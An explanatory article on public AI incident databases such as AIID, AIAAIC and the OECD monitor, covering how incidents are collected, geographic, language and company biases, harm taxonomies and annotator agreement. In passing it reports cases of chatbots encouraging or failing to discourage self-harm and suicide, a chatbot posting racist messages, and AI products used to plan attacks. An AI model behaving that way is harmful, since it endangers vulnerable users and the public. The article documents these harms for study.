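# Coverage, Geographic and Language Bias in AI Incident Databases

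## How an incident gets into a database

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports about events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. The idea comes from older safety fields. Aviation authorities keep files on crashes and near misses, and computer security organisations keep lists of known software flaws, so that others can avoid the same failure. AI incident databases cover very different kinds of events, such as an autonomous car killing a pedestrian, a face recognition system leading police to arrest an innocent person, or a fraudster using a cloned voice to extract money. Airlines have to report crashes, but hardly anyone has to report harm done by AI, so these databases depend on what journalists and volunteers happen to report.

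### The main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to run the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. They do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

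The causal test excludes an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A leak of staff data from a company's AI project, for example, does not qualify if the cause was ordinary bad access controls. A made-up legal citation qualifies once a lawyer files it in court, but normally not if someone catches it in a private draft. An event is a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot is a near miss if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects its own fault and shuts down. Reports of a risk without an event can still enter as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this second tier after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue.

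The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public, and its curators work by hand. Its scope is wider than AIID's, covering controversies as well as incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing among the impacts AIAAIC emphasises.

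The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses software to collect incidents for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among an event's articles overrides the event's original label. The published procedure has no step at which a person approves an entry.

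The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The legal rights include intellectual property, so a Dutch company's lawsuit against OpenAI over scraped product data counts as an incident.

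The fourth database often mentioned, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, collects no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to reclassify AIID's records, currently 1,600, by risk, cause and severity. Any event that AIID missed is therefore missing from the tracker too, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is complete.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID in spring 2026, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. AIID attaches several reports to one incident where it can, and it held 6,173 reports in May (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Both databases have grown fast since. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined in early December. AIID added 148 incident numbers between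 May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It had reached number 1828 by mid-November, though the numbering can run ahead of the true total because editors retire duplicates. AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024.

### Human editors and automated collection

In spring 2026, AIM had about six times as many incidents as AIID, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on substantially overlapping sources. Part of the gap comes from differences in how the two databases turn articles into entries.

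AIM adds articles to an event for four days, but coverage of a serious harm goes on for much longer. If a fatal crash in March led to a lawsuit in June and a settlement the following year, AIID's editors would attach all three stories to one incident, because their guide treats a lawsuit as a later stage of the same event. In AIM, the second and third stories may each become a new entry, and the OECD warns that articles after the fourth day are likely to end up as separate events. The software compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to merge them, but this does not catch every duplicate. An entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books that Anthropic reached with authors in 2025. The summary mentions a Croatian novelist, so a new local article probably prompted the entry.

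Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives (entries based on an article about a trend or many cases). A similar search of AIID returned 12 entries, six of them individual cases. The comparison is rough because the searches used different filters and AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as acts, but AIM did not yield more individual cases despite having far more entries.

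AIM's hazards need even more care. Those it logged on 2 December 2026 included a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity, a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes, and a Swiss regulator's remarks on cyber risk. The OECD describes the monitor as tracking "media discourse", which fits these entries. AIID's editors would normally not count any of the three as incidents, because their rules exclude forecasts and general warnings.

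A weakness of human editing is that it depends on very few people. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received by spring 2026, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. AIID's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. It shows the same 934 anonymous reports, so the two counts probably date from about the same time. If so, Atherton supplied about 57% of all submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to follow the foreign press. A change in what one editor reads, or in how much time he has to read, could noticeably change AIID's totals.

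Edited entries can still differ greatly in scale, though each adds one to the count. AIID's Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, an autonomous bus in Japan hit a stone wall and nobody was injured.

### Six filters

Much of the selection happens before any editor or classifier sees a report. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel of six filters (detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope). They give one example of an incident that is likely to reach a database and one that is unlikely to. In the first, a US chatbot produces a shocking output that goes viral on social media, and the company issues a statement. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes.

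First, someone has to be able to detect the harm. The chatbot's user can see the offending text, but a refused borrower sees only the refusal and would need to know how other applicants fared to suspect a pattern. Then someone has to attribute the harm to AI, which is trivial in the chatbot case but difficult for a borrower who may not know that a model scored the application. Next, someone has to create a record that survives. Viral posts provide one within hours, but in the credit example the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

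The fourth filter, disclosure, requires the record to reach someone who will report it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have full documentation of their systems but poor incentives to let outsiders see some of what they find. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems and with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. California has a narrower rule for a handful of frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in 2027. None of the three laws requires anyone to publish the reports, so a harm can be reported through an official channel and still never reach a public database.

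An incident enters AIID only if a contributor comes across a report of it and submits that report. It enters AIM only if Event Registry carries an article about it and tags the article as being about AI, so AIM would probably miss a story about unfair lending that never mentions an algorithm.

Last, the report has to fit the database's scope. Even a careful statistical study of the credit model might not produce an AIID incident, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity on its own as an issue until someone can point to identifiable events. Other harms fall between the two extremes and are held back by one particular filter. Some cases of algorithmic bias surface only because a victim sues, and governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

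The losses at each filter multiply. Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates, so the ones here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose each of the six filters passes 80% of the incidents of one kind of harm that reach it. Then 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the original incidents enter the database. If each filter passes 50% of another kind, only 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, get in. The first kind's pass rate at each filter is only 1.6 times the second's, but it ends up in the database at 17 times the rate. The two harms could therefore be equally common even if the database had 17 entries of the first kind for every one of the second.

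Fixing one filter does not close a gap like this. If better translation tools raised the capture rate for the second kind of incident from 50% to 100%, its overall share would double to 3.1%, still about an eighth of the first kind's.

### Missing technical detail

Dependence on the news also limits what an entry can contain. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 poster that became a paper in 2023, compared the fields of three early databases and found that they covered an incident's sector and place reasonably well, but its causes, impacts and aftermath badly. Turri and Dzombak wanted records of inputs and outputs, training data and each retraining, because without them an analyst can see that a system failed but not why. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that by 2023 Turri, Dzombak and several others were arguing that media reports generally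 lack the technical detail needed to learn from a failure. It mentions one well-documented exception, the first killing of a pedestrian by an autonomous vehicle, and notes that most AIID incidents have no reports of that kind.

The databases have since taken steps to rely less on news. In December 2022 AIID opened a channel through which organisations involved in an incident can file their own account. Schwartz modelled it on practice in computer security (*Introducing AI Incident Responses*, 2022). AIID's current guide also ranks a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure above a news story as the main source for a new entry. In mid-November 2026, for example, AIID's front page featured notices from a New York medical school, the research organisation Epoch AI and the Japanese city where the bus hit the wall. The city's notice gives the minute of the collision and the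 number of passengers, and lists the cause as unknown. The OECD plans to add court rulings and an open submission process to AIM, but for now AIM still relies on news.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer and more specialised collection, goes furthest in recording technical details. It catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools, and requires fields such as the system's autonomy and how the failure began to be filled in or explicitly marked "missing". Its analysis leaves out some of the most useful fields, including how much access the agent's tools had and whether its safeguards had worked, because too few public sources contained this information. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 750 AIID incidents, similarly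 treats some uncertainty about technical details as unavoidable. Companies hold most of the missing information. In May 2026, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) was still calling for a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports and an anonymous channel through which engineers could contribute without fear for their jobs.

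## Which countries, languages and harms are missing

The databases lack technical detail, and they also omit many incidents. None of the studies below could measure how many, because none had an independent count of real incidents to compare with the entries. They measured the make-up of the databases, such as the share of entries from one country or about one company. Claims about what is missing mostly rest on reasoning about how harms become news, and many appear only in a paper's list of limitations.

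### Countries

Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, estimated that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of AIM's incidents and 4.2% of AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, about 18% of the world's population. Africa's share of incidents was therefore about 0.07 times its share of population in AIM and 0.23 times in AIID.

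Both percentages are averages, and Iradukunda does not explain how they were calculated. If every month counts equally, a quiet month in 2020 affects the result as much as a busy one in 2026. AIID's editors search African news sites and fact-checking services, which may partly explain the difference between the two databases. AIM probably has more African entries in total because it is much larger. The percentages would give about 120 incidents in AIM and 61 in AIID if applied to the spring 2026 totals, though AIM's probably include more duplicates.

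AIAAIC has a field for country, which AIID lacked when Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the two databases in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. They counted the 905 incidents in AIAAIC on 5 May 2024. The table compares their figures for the leading countries with rounded shares of world population.

| Country | AIAAIC incidents | Share of incidents | Share of world population | Ratio |
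|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 4.2% | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.8% | 8 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 17% | 0.3 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 18% | 0.1 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4 |

Another 47 entries were labelled "Global", either alone or together with the US. No Latin American or African country was on the list, so none had more than 18 entries labelled with that country alone, although Brazil has about five times as many people as Canada. The country field can refer to where an incident originated or where it mainly took effect, so some of the American entries may concern American products that harmed people elsewhere.

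India has a large English-language press, so language alone is unlikely to explain why it had fewer than half as many entries as China. The publications contributors read may matter more. AIAAIC has no field for the source of a report, but AIID does, and Agarwal and Nene found that its eight most common sources were all American or British. The Guardian came first with 143 reports.

Weak reporting rules may also play a part. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that India has no comprehensive AI law and that its cybersecurity and data protection rules leave gaps on AI. Reporting to the existing databases is voluntary, and the paper argues that this leads to under-reporting of failures in critical infrastructure. But this argument about incentives would also apply to many richer countries.

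Population is a poor baseline because harm depends on contact with AI, which varies widely between populations. Africa's share of the world's AI use would be a better one. If Africa accounted for 6% of AI use (an invented figure), the ratios would rise to 0.22 for AIM and 0.70 for AIID. At 4.2%, AIID would show no gap. Africans probably use less AI per head than the rest of the world, so the ratios based on population exaggerate the gap.

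Use is an imperfect measure too. People can suffer from a deepfake or a cyberattack without ever using an AI system, and the same amount of use may do more harm in some places than in others. Iradukunda cites research showing that models are less safe in languages with little training data, and many Africans speak such languages. If Africa had 6% of the world's AI use but each hour of use there caused twice as much harm as elsewhere, Africa's share of the harm would be (0.06 × 2) / (0.06 × 2 + 0.94), or about 11%, and AIID's ratio would fall back to 0.37.

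Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, published these figures on AIID's own blog after two of the people behind AIID had commented on a draft. The post attributes the gap to missing reports rather than to the databases, because "harms that never go public go unreported" and few people in Africa monitor harm from AI. The African incidents that are recorded are mostly deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are comparatively easy to discover. An editor who searched harder would find more incidents reported in African newspapers, but not a faulty welfare algorithm that no journalist had investigated.

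Iradukunda therefore wants funders to support local journalists, researchers and civil society groups. A single good investigation can reveal a lot, as a July 2026 report did when it described how the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three other widely available AI products to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. People all over the world use the same products, so the gap in African reporting also hides evidence that matters elsewhere.

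### Languages

McGregor (2021) acknowledged in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that most people submitting reports to AIID were in the English-speaking world, although people from 157 countries had visited the site. Every report was in English until August 2022, when McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that AIID would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. The site would appear only in English and Spanish at first, because the team had people who could correct mistakes in both. Even between those two languages, the translations were "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent".

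The change seems to have had little effect on which reports were added. Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* and describe its reports as almost exclusively from English-language media. They mention this as a limitation and give no count, so they could have missed a modest rise in reports in other languages.

Translation only helps once someone has found an article. Suppose a Brazilian newspaper reports in Portuguese that an algorithm has wrongly cut off people's benefits. The story reaches AIID only if a reader who knows about the database submits it, or if an editor goes looking for such stories. A Portuguese submission form would make submitting easier but would not make more people aware of AIID. AIID's editors now search regional sources, so they can find these stories without relying on readers, as long as some outlet has covered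 the harm.

AIM does not depend on volunteers, but it is hard to tell which languages it covers. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the method used before November 2024, mentions more than 150,000 English articles a day. The OECD's current description gives the same number without the word "English" and cites "reputable international news outlets" but lists no languages. Elsewhere the OECD writes of 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, so someone may have confused articles with sources.

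If AIM added other languages in November 2024, that change alone could have produced an upward trend in its counts for countries such as Brazil. The OECD is reclassifying older entries with the new method, but this does not recover articles that the old system never collected. The old detector's 90% recall is the share of incidents it recognised in a test set of news sentences, and does not measure how many of the world's incidents made the news.

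Studies of the news can also leave out languages other than English. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in six countries, including India and South Africa, but its sample contains only articles in English, so stories that appeared only in Hindi or Zulu would be missing.

### Well-known companies

*From Incidents to Insights* gives the most detailed account of who appears in AIID, covering 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Two of its authors sorted the harmed parties into eight overlapping groups. Members of the public, harmed while doing something they could not reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or crossing a border, appear in 39% of incidents. Users of the system appear in 35%, and vulnerable people, such as children or the poor, in 34%. The other groups are employees, organisations, prominent people, nature, and "participants",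 such as job applicants whom an employer's software screens.

Richards, Benn and Zilka warn that these shares do not represent AI harm in general. Seven incidents, for example, involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. The researchers think this may reflect who submits reports, since a small team of AIID editors submitted many of those on police and other government systems. The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, does not indicate its importance either. One prolific contributor said they stopped adding articles when the articles no longer contained anything new, or when time ran out.

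Big Tech companies developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. The 16 companies classed as Big Tech include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tesla, and crashes of Tesla cars account for 41 incidents, or about 4% of the database. There is some evidence that AIID concentrated too much on famous American companies, at least in the early years, when the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, ran the database. McGregor wrote in 2021 that people working at partner organisations had reported much of the original data, and he called this a major reason why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI, YouTube and Microsoft were among the most reported companies. Even so, much smaller organisations developed the systems in more than half of the incidents.

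Billions of people use these companies' products, so even a perfect database would probably show them in a large share of incidents. Whether 35% is too much depends on their share of all AI harm, and none of these studies estimates that. Raw counts can be misleading. In May 2024, for example, Agarwal and Nene found 39 AIID incidents with Tesla as the deployer and 12 with Cruise, a robotaxi company. Cruise had a far smaller fleet, so it had many more incidents per car. That might mean its cars were more dangerous, that reporters watched driverless taxis more closely, or that robotaxis spend more of the day on the road under computer control.

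Some crashes are also more newsworthy than others. Richards, Benn and Zilka noticed that when a Tesla hit a parked police car or fire engine, journalists were more inclined to blame the company than the driver. If such crashes also get more coverage, AIID will overrepresent them relative to ordinary collisions. The figure of 41 therefore shows that Tesla crashes are a recurring problem, but it can't be used to compare Tesla with other manufacturers.

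Companies could correct some of these distortions by reporting incidents themselves, but they rarely do. AIID's editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had issued on its own initiative. (One passage in the paper gives the total number of responses as 64, but 163 fits its statement that 97% did not qualify.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that started posting racist messages within a day of its release. Apparently, no company submitted any of the five directly through the channel that AIID had set up for the purpose.

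Most of the other "responses" were companies' comments to journalists or reactions from third parties. One case, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, has 21 responses, including some from parents, the school, the police and politicians. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. The figures probably understate how often companies respond, because a statement counts only if someone submits it to AIID and an editor tags it.

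### Harms at work

Sometimes a harm is in the database but hard to find. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) looked for harms to workers in AIM and AIID. AIM has a filter for workers, which in August 2024 returned 600 US incidents dating from January 2023 onwards. AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, and Ledford judged 57 of them to be about labour.

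The search results depended heavily on the words used. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but they all concerned software that assigns shifts. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, of which 11 were relevant, and many of the rest concerned matters such as settlements with consumers. A researcher who searched for only one or two obvious terms could easily conclude that AIID had hardly anything on labour.

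AIM's figure of 600 is not comparable with AIID's 57. AIM labelled 35% of the worker incidents as future threats, and without those about 390 remain. Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set. AIM also counted people who build AI systems as workers, whereas Ledford left out hiring and firing inside AI companies.

AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where disputes over copyright and actors' likenesses had received a lot of press, especially during the Hollywood strikes. Ledford suspects the sector is over-represented. In AIAAIC, 21% of incidents were in media, entertainment, sports and the arts. The similar concentration in both databases is some evidence for this, but generative AI did affect creative work early, and Ledford had no separate measure of harm by industry. AIM also replaced its classification system three months after Ledford's search,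 so a new search might produce a different pattern.

### Harms that build up slowly

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic and new harms most often, especially if the victim is an articulate English speaker with money. They expect slow and diffuse harms to be missed, above all where the victims are marginalised or live in remote places. The usual definition of an incident makes this worse. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, both of which treat an incident as a single event. AIAAIC also calls it "sudden". If people gradually lose the ability to think critically because they rely on chatbots, there is no single event to record.

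One of the study's main results is that most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves, often because someone else had used it maliciously, for example to make a deepfake. But Li and colleagues point out that some of the cumulative harms they could not see, such as addiction and isolation, may mainly affect users. If the databases covered those harms as well as they cover deepfakes, users might make up a much larger share of the victims.

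Other harms stay hidden because the people who know about them have good reason to keep quiet, such as an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules or a developer that discovers a flaw during testing. Li and colleagues think that both kinds of case are under-reported and that deepfake impersonations may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, but they did not measure either effect.

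The largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, about a third, and addiction and compulsive use for 79. The authors warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most, because dependence develops in private and seldom produces anything to report. Their coding scheme also had a category for desensitisation, but no incident fell into it.

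A slow harm can still enter an incident database if it ends in a sudden one. In one case that Jiao and colleagues describe, a fourteen-year-old became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI over several months and then died by suicide. The death made the news, but a teenager who became just as attached and only lost touch with friends would probably never appear in a database. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as loss of life, so the months of dependence appear only in a separate field for what went wrong with the system.

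Jiao and colleagues did not record the country of each incident, and they caution that their figures are not global, since the three databases rely mainly on English-language sources. They also had no accounts from children themselves. Every incident reached them through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator.

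## Classifying harms and rating their severity

An editor has to decide where an incident begins and ends before anyone can classify it. AIID has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk prediction system to look for welfare fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. They lost their benefits, thousands of households fell into debt, and many children ended up in foster care. The government eventually resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that editors could record all of this as one event or treat the harm to each family as a separate incident. It is also unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use and when, if ever, the harm ended.

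The way journalists report events often determines whether editors record them as one entry or several. Reporters described a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, in enough detail for it to have its own entry. Russia's wider use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine is also one entry, because the reports discuss it as a long-running campaign. Another entry covers an American regulator's investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, although some other Tesla crashes have their own entries.

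Popular chatbots make the problem worse, because one fault can harm thousands of people in similar ways. AIID's team has proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, involve the same system and cause similar harm. Without such a rule, the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

### Tangible and intangible harm

AIID's main system for classifying harm comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains the framework behind it, which grew out of a year spent annotating about 100 AIID incidents. The framework divides harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly. Discrimination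 and loss of privacy count as intangible, even if they have visible consequences.

The distinction between tangible and intangible harm matters because annotators agreed more about tangible harm, and were most consistent about deaths. They disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened at all. In one case, an AI-powered camera used by a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. In the version of the taxonomy used for AIID, CSET decided not to separate intangible harms that had happened from those that might have, partly because the reports often lacked the necessary detail.

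Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, according to *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the AI Incident Database's guide to the taxonomy's fields. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, more examples and extra questions about each incident's setting reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators' cultural and personal backgrounds differ. They give no agreement score, so it is hard to tell how much disagreement remained. When they wrote, 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had a CSET classification, so a chart based on those fields would leave out over 70% of them.

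A second taxonomy, applied to 188 incidents, classifies the technical causes of failures. Annotators label each cause as known or potential and record the passage from the news report that supports the label. This lets others check the annotators' reasoning, though it does not make annotators agree.

### The AIAAIC taxonomy

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) wanted the taxonomy in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* to be usable by the general public, journalists and campaigners. They thought most existing taxonomies were too narrow or unclear and mainly served governments and practitioners. More than 25 volunteers joined through an open call that began in June 2023. The group met at least every two weeks and made decisions by rough consensus. It surveyed about 50 users of the AIAAIC Repository, reviewed earlier taxonomies and drew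 on more than 1,500 AIAAIC entries. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | Number of specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Impersonation, loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury, property damage |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction, radicalisation |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings, monopolisation |
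| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination, loss of privacy |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Stereotyping, job losses |
| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference, concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions, electronic waste |

Annotators can assign several harms to one incident and must mark each as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. The label therefore depends on what a journalist chose to write as well as what happened.

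In the Dutch scandal, for example, at least three specific harms clearly apply and are actual: loss of benefits, financial loss, and discrimination, since the system treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. Hoffmann and Frase name two harms in their example of the same case, financial loss (tangible) and disparate treatment (intangible).

Two careful annotators could easily disagree about the other labels. The AIAAIC taxonomy defines defamation broadly enough that a false accusation of fraud might count, and an annotator might also add the loss of due process. An annotator would mark trauma as actual or potential depending on the article. None of the 69 harms describes the removal of a child from its parents, so an annotator would have to file this under something like trauma or leave it out.

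Nearly half of AIAAIC's entries concern the United States, so the categories may have inherited the gaps in the collection. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that drawing on diverse entries from around the world makes the taxonomy more comprehensive. They also cite the volunteers' range of countries and professions, and the lack of funding from companies or governments. In addition to the entries, the group consulted human rights charters and outside experts on subjects such as law and sustainability.

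This is a reasonable defence of the list of categories, because a category can exist even if hardly any incidents fall into it. The finer divisions may still reflect what gets reported. For example, two of the four autonomy harms concern copyright and control over one's own likeness, and AIAAIC's largest sector is media and entertainment. The defence doesn't apply to the counts within each category, because a harm with few entries in the repository will still have few under a better label.

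Databases also differ in what they record. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that AIAAIC and AIID had in common in May 2024: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIID recorded who had been harmed, but AIAAIC did not do so in the same way. Only paying members could see AIAAIC's data on harms. A researcher combining the two databases would have had to reclassify most of the harms.

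Agarwal and Nene also looked at six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought that three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. Two concerned the use of other companies' images or videos to train AI models, and the third was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. The OECD's current definition covers breaches of intellectual property rights, so the first two might count under it. Agarwal and Nene infer from such cases, and from the reliance on individual judgement, that the databases probably contain misclassified entries, but they did not measure how many.

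### Measuring agreement

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their taxonomy on 39 incidents. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, they produced more than 1,000 annotations, compared them and revised definitions that had caused disagreement. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, for each incident. The group expected the average to rise towards 1 (perfect agreement) as the taxonomy improved, but the paper reports no values. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. A rising average would not necessarily have shown that the definitions had improved, because people who discuss the same cases every week may come to share habits that the written definitions do not convey.

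A simple percentage of agreement would not have been enough. Suppose two annotators label ten incidents as severe or not severe. They agree that one is severe and seven are not, and each labels a different one of the remaining two as severe. They agree on 80% of the incidents, which sounds good.

Alpha compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The annotators assigned 20 labels, four "severe" and 16 "not severe". Two labels picked at random from this pool would differ with probability 2 × (4/20) × (16/19), or about 34%. The annotators disagreed on 20% of incidents. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41.

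If the second annotator had labelled every incident "not severe" without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 80% of incidents, because the first annotator gave that label to eight of the ten. But alpha would have been −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Alpha's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others, as is usual when annotators rate severe harms.

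*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the AIAAIC taxonomy, 1.7. Its data consist of 816 annotations made in March and April 2024. These are probably some of the annotations from the AIAAIC group's tests, because Vei and Giudici had belonged to the group and the dates fall within its testing period. If so, they cover at most 39 incidents, even though the paper describes some of its counts as numbers of incidents. The paper also lists "psychological" and "emotional & psychological" as separate categories, perhaps because the group renamed one during the tests. It gives no score for agreement between annotators.

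### Severity ratings

CSET's framework left severity for future work, and Agarwal and Nene found it hard to judge from what AIID and AIAAIC recorded. The most developed scale is in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes its original ten categories: physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

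Each category has five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. Like the databases, the scale misses harms that build up slowly. The levels are not equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

A language model first summarises the incident and identifies the harms, then rates their severity from that structured information alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes. In early spot checks, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a rating one or two points away from a human's, a large difference on a five-point scale. These differences were more common in qualitative categories, where the rating depends more on the wording of the reports.

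MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents, using only the reports in the database. They rated the severity of each incident in ten categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings, and assigned several other labels, including a risk level under the EU's AI Act. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers, which MIT compared with those of eight language models.

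For the ordered scales, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa. Like alpha, it corrects for chance, but it also weights disagreements by the square of their size, so 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 2 against 3. Kappa between the two human reviewers was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. Most categories are irrelevant to any one incident, so most of the 100 severity ratings were probably "negligible", in which case a few disagreements would lower kappa considerably. Even so, 0.31 is weak agreement for two people with the same instructions and documents.

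Several models matched or exceeded the human score on severity without changes to their instructions. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. MIT then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' explanations for their ratings and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human score on everything.

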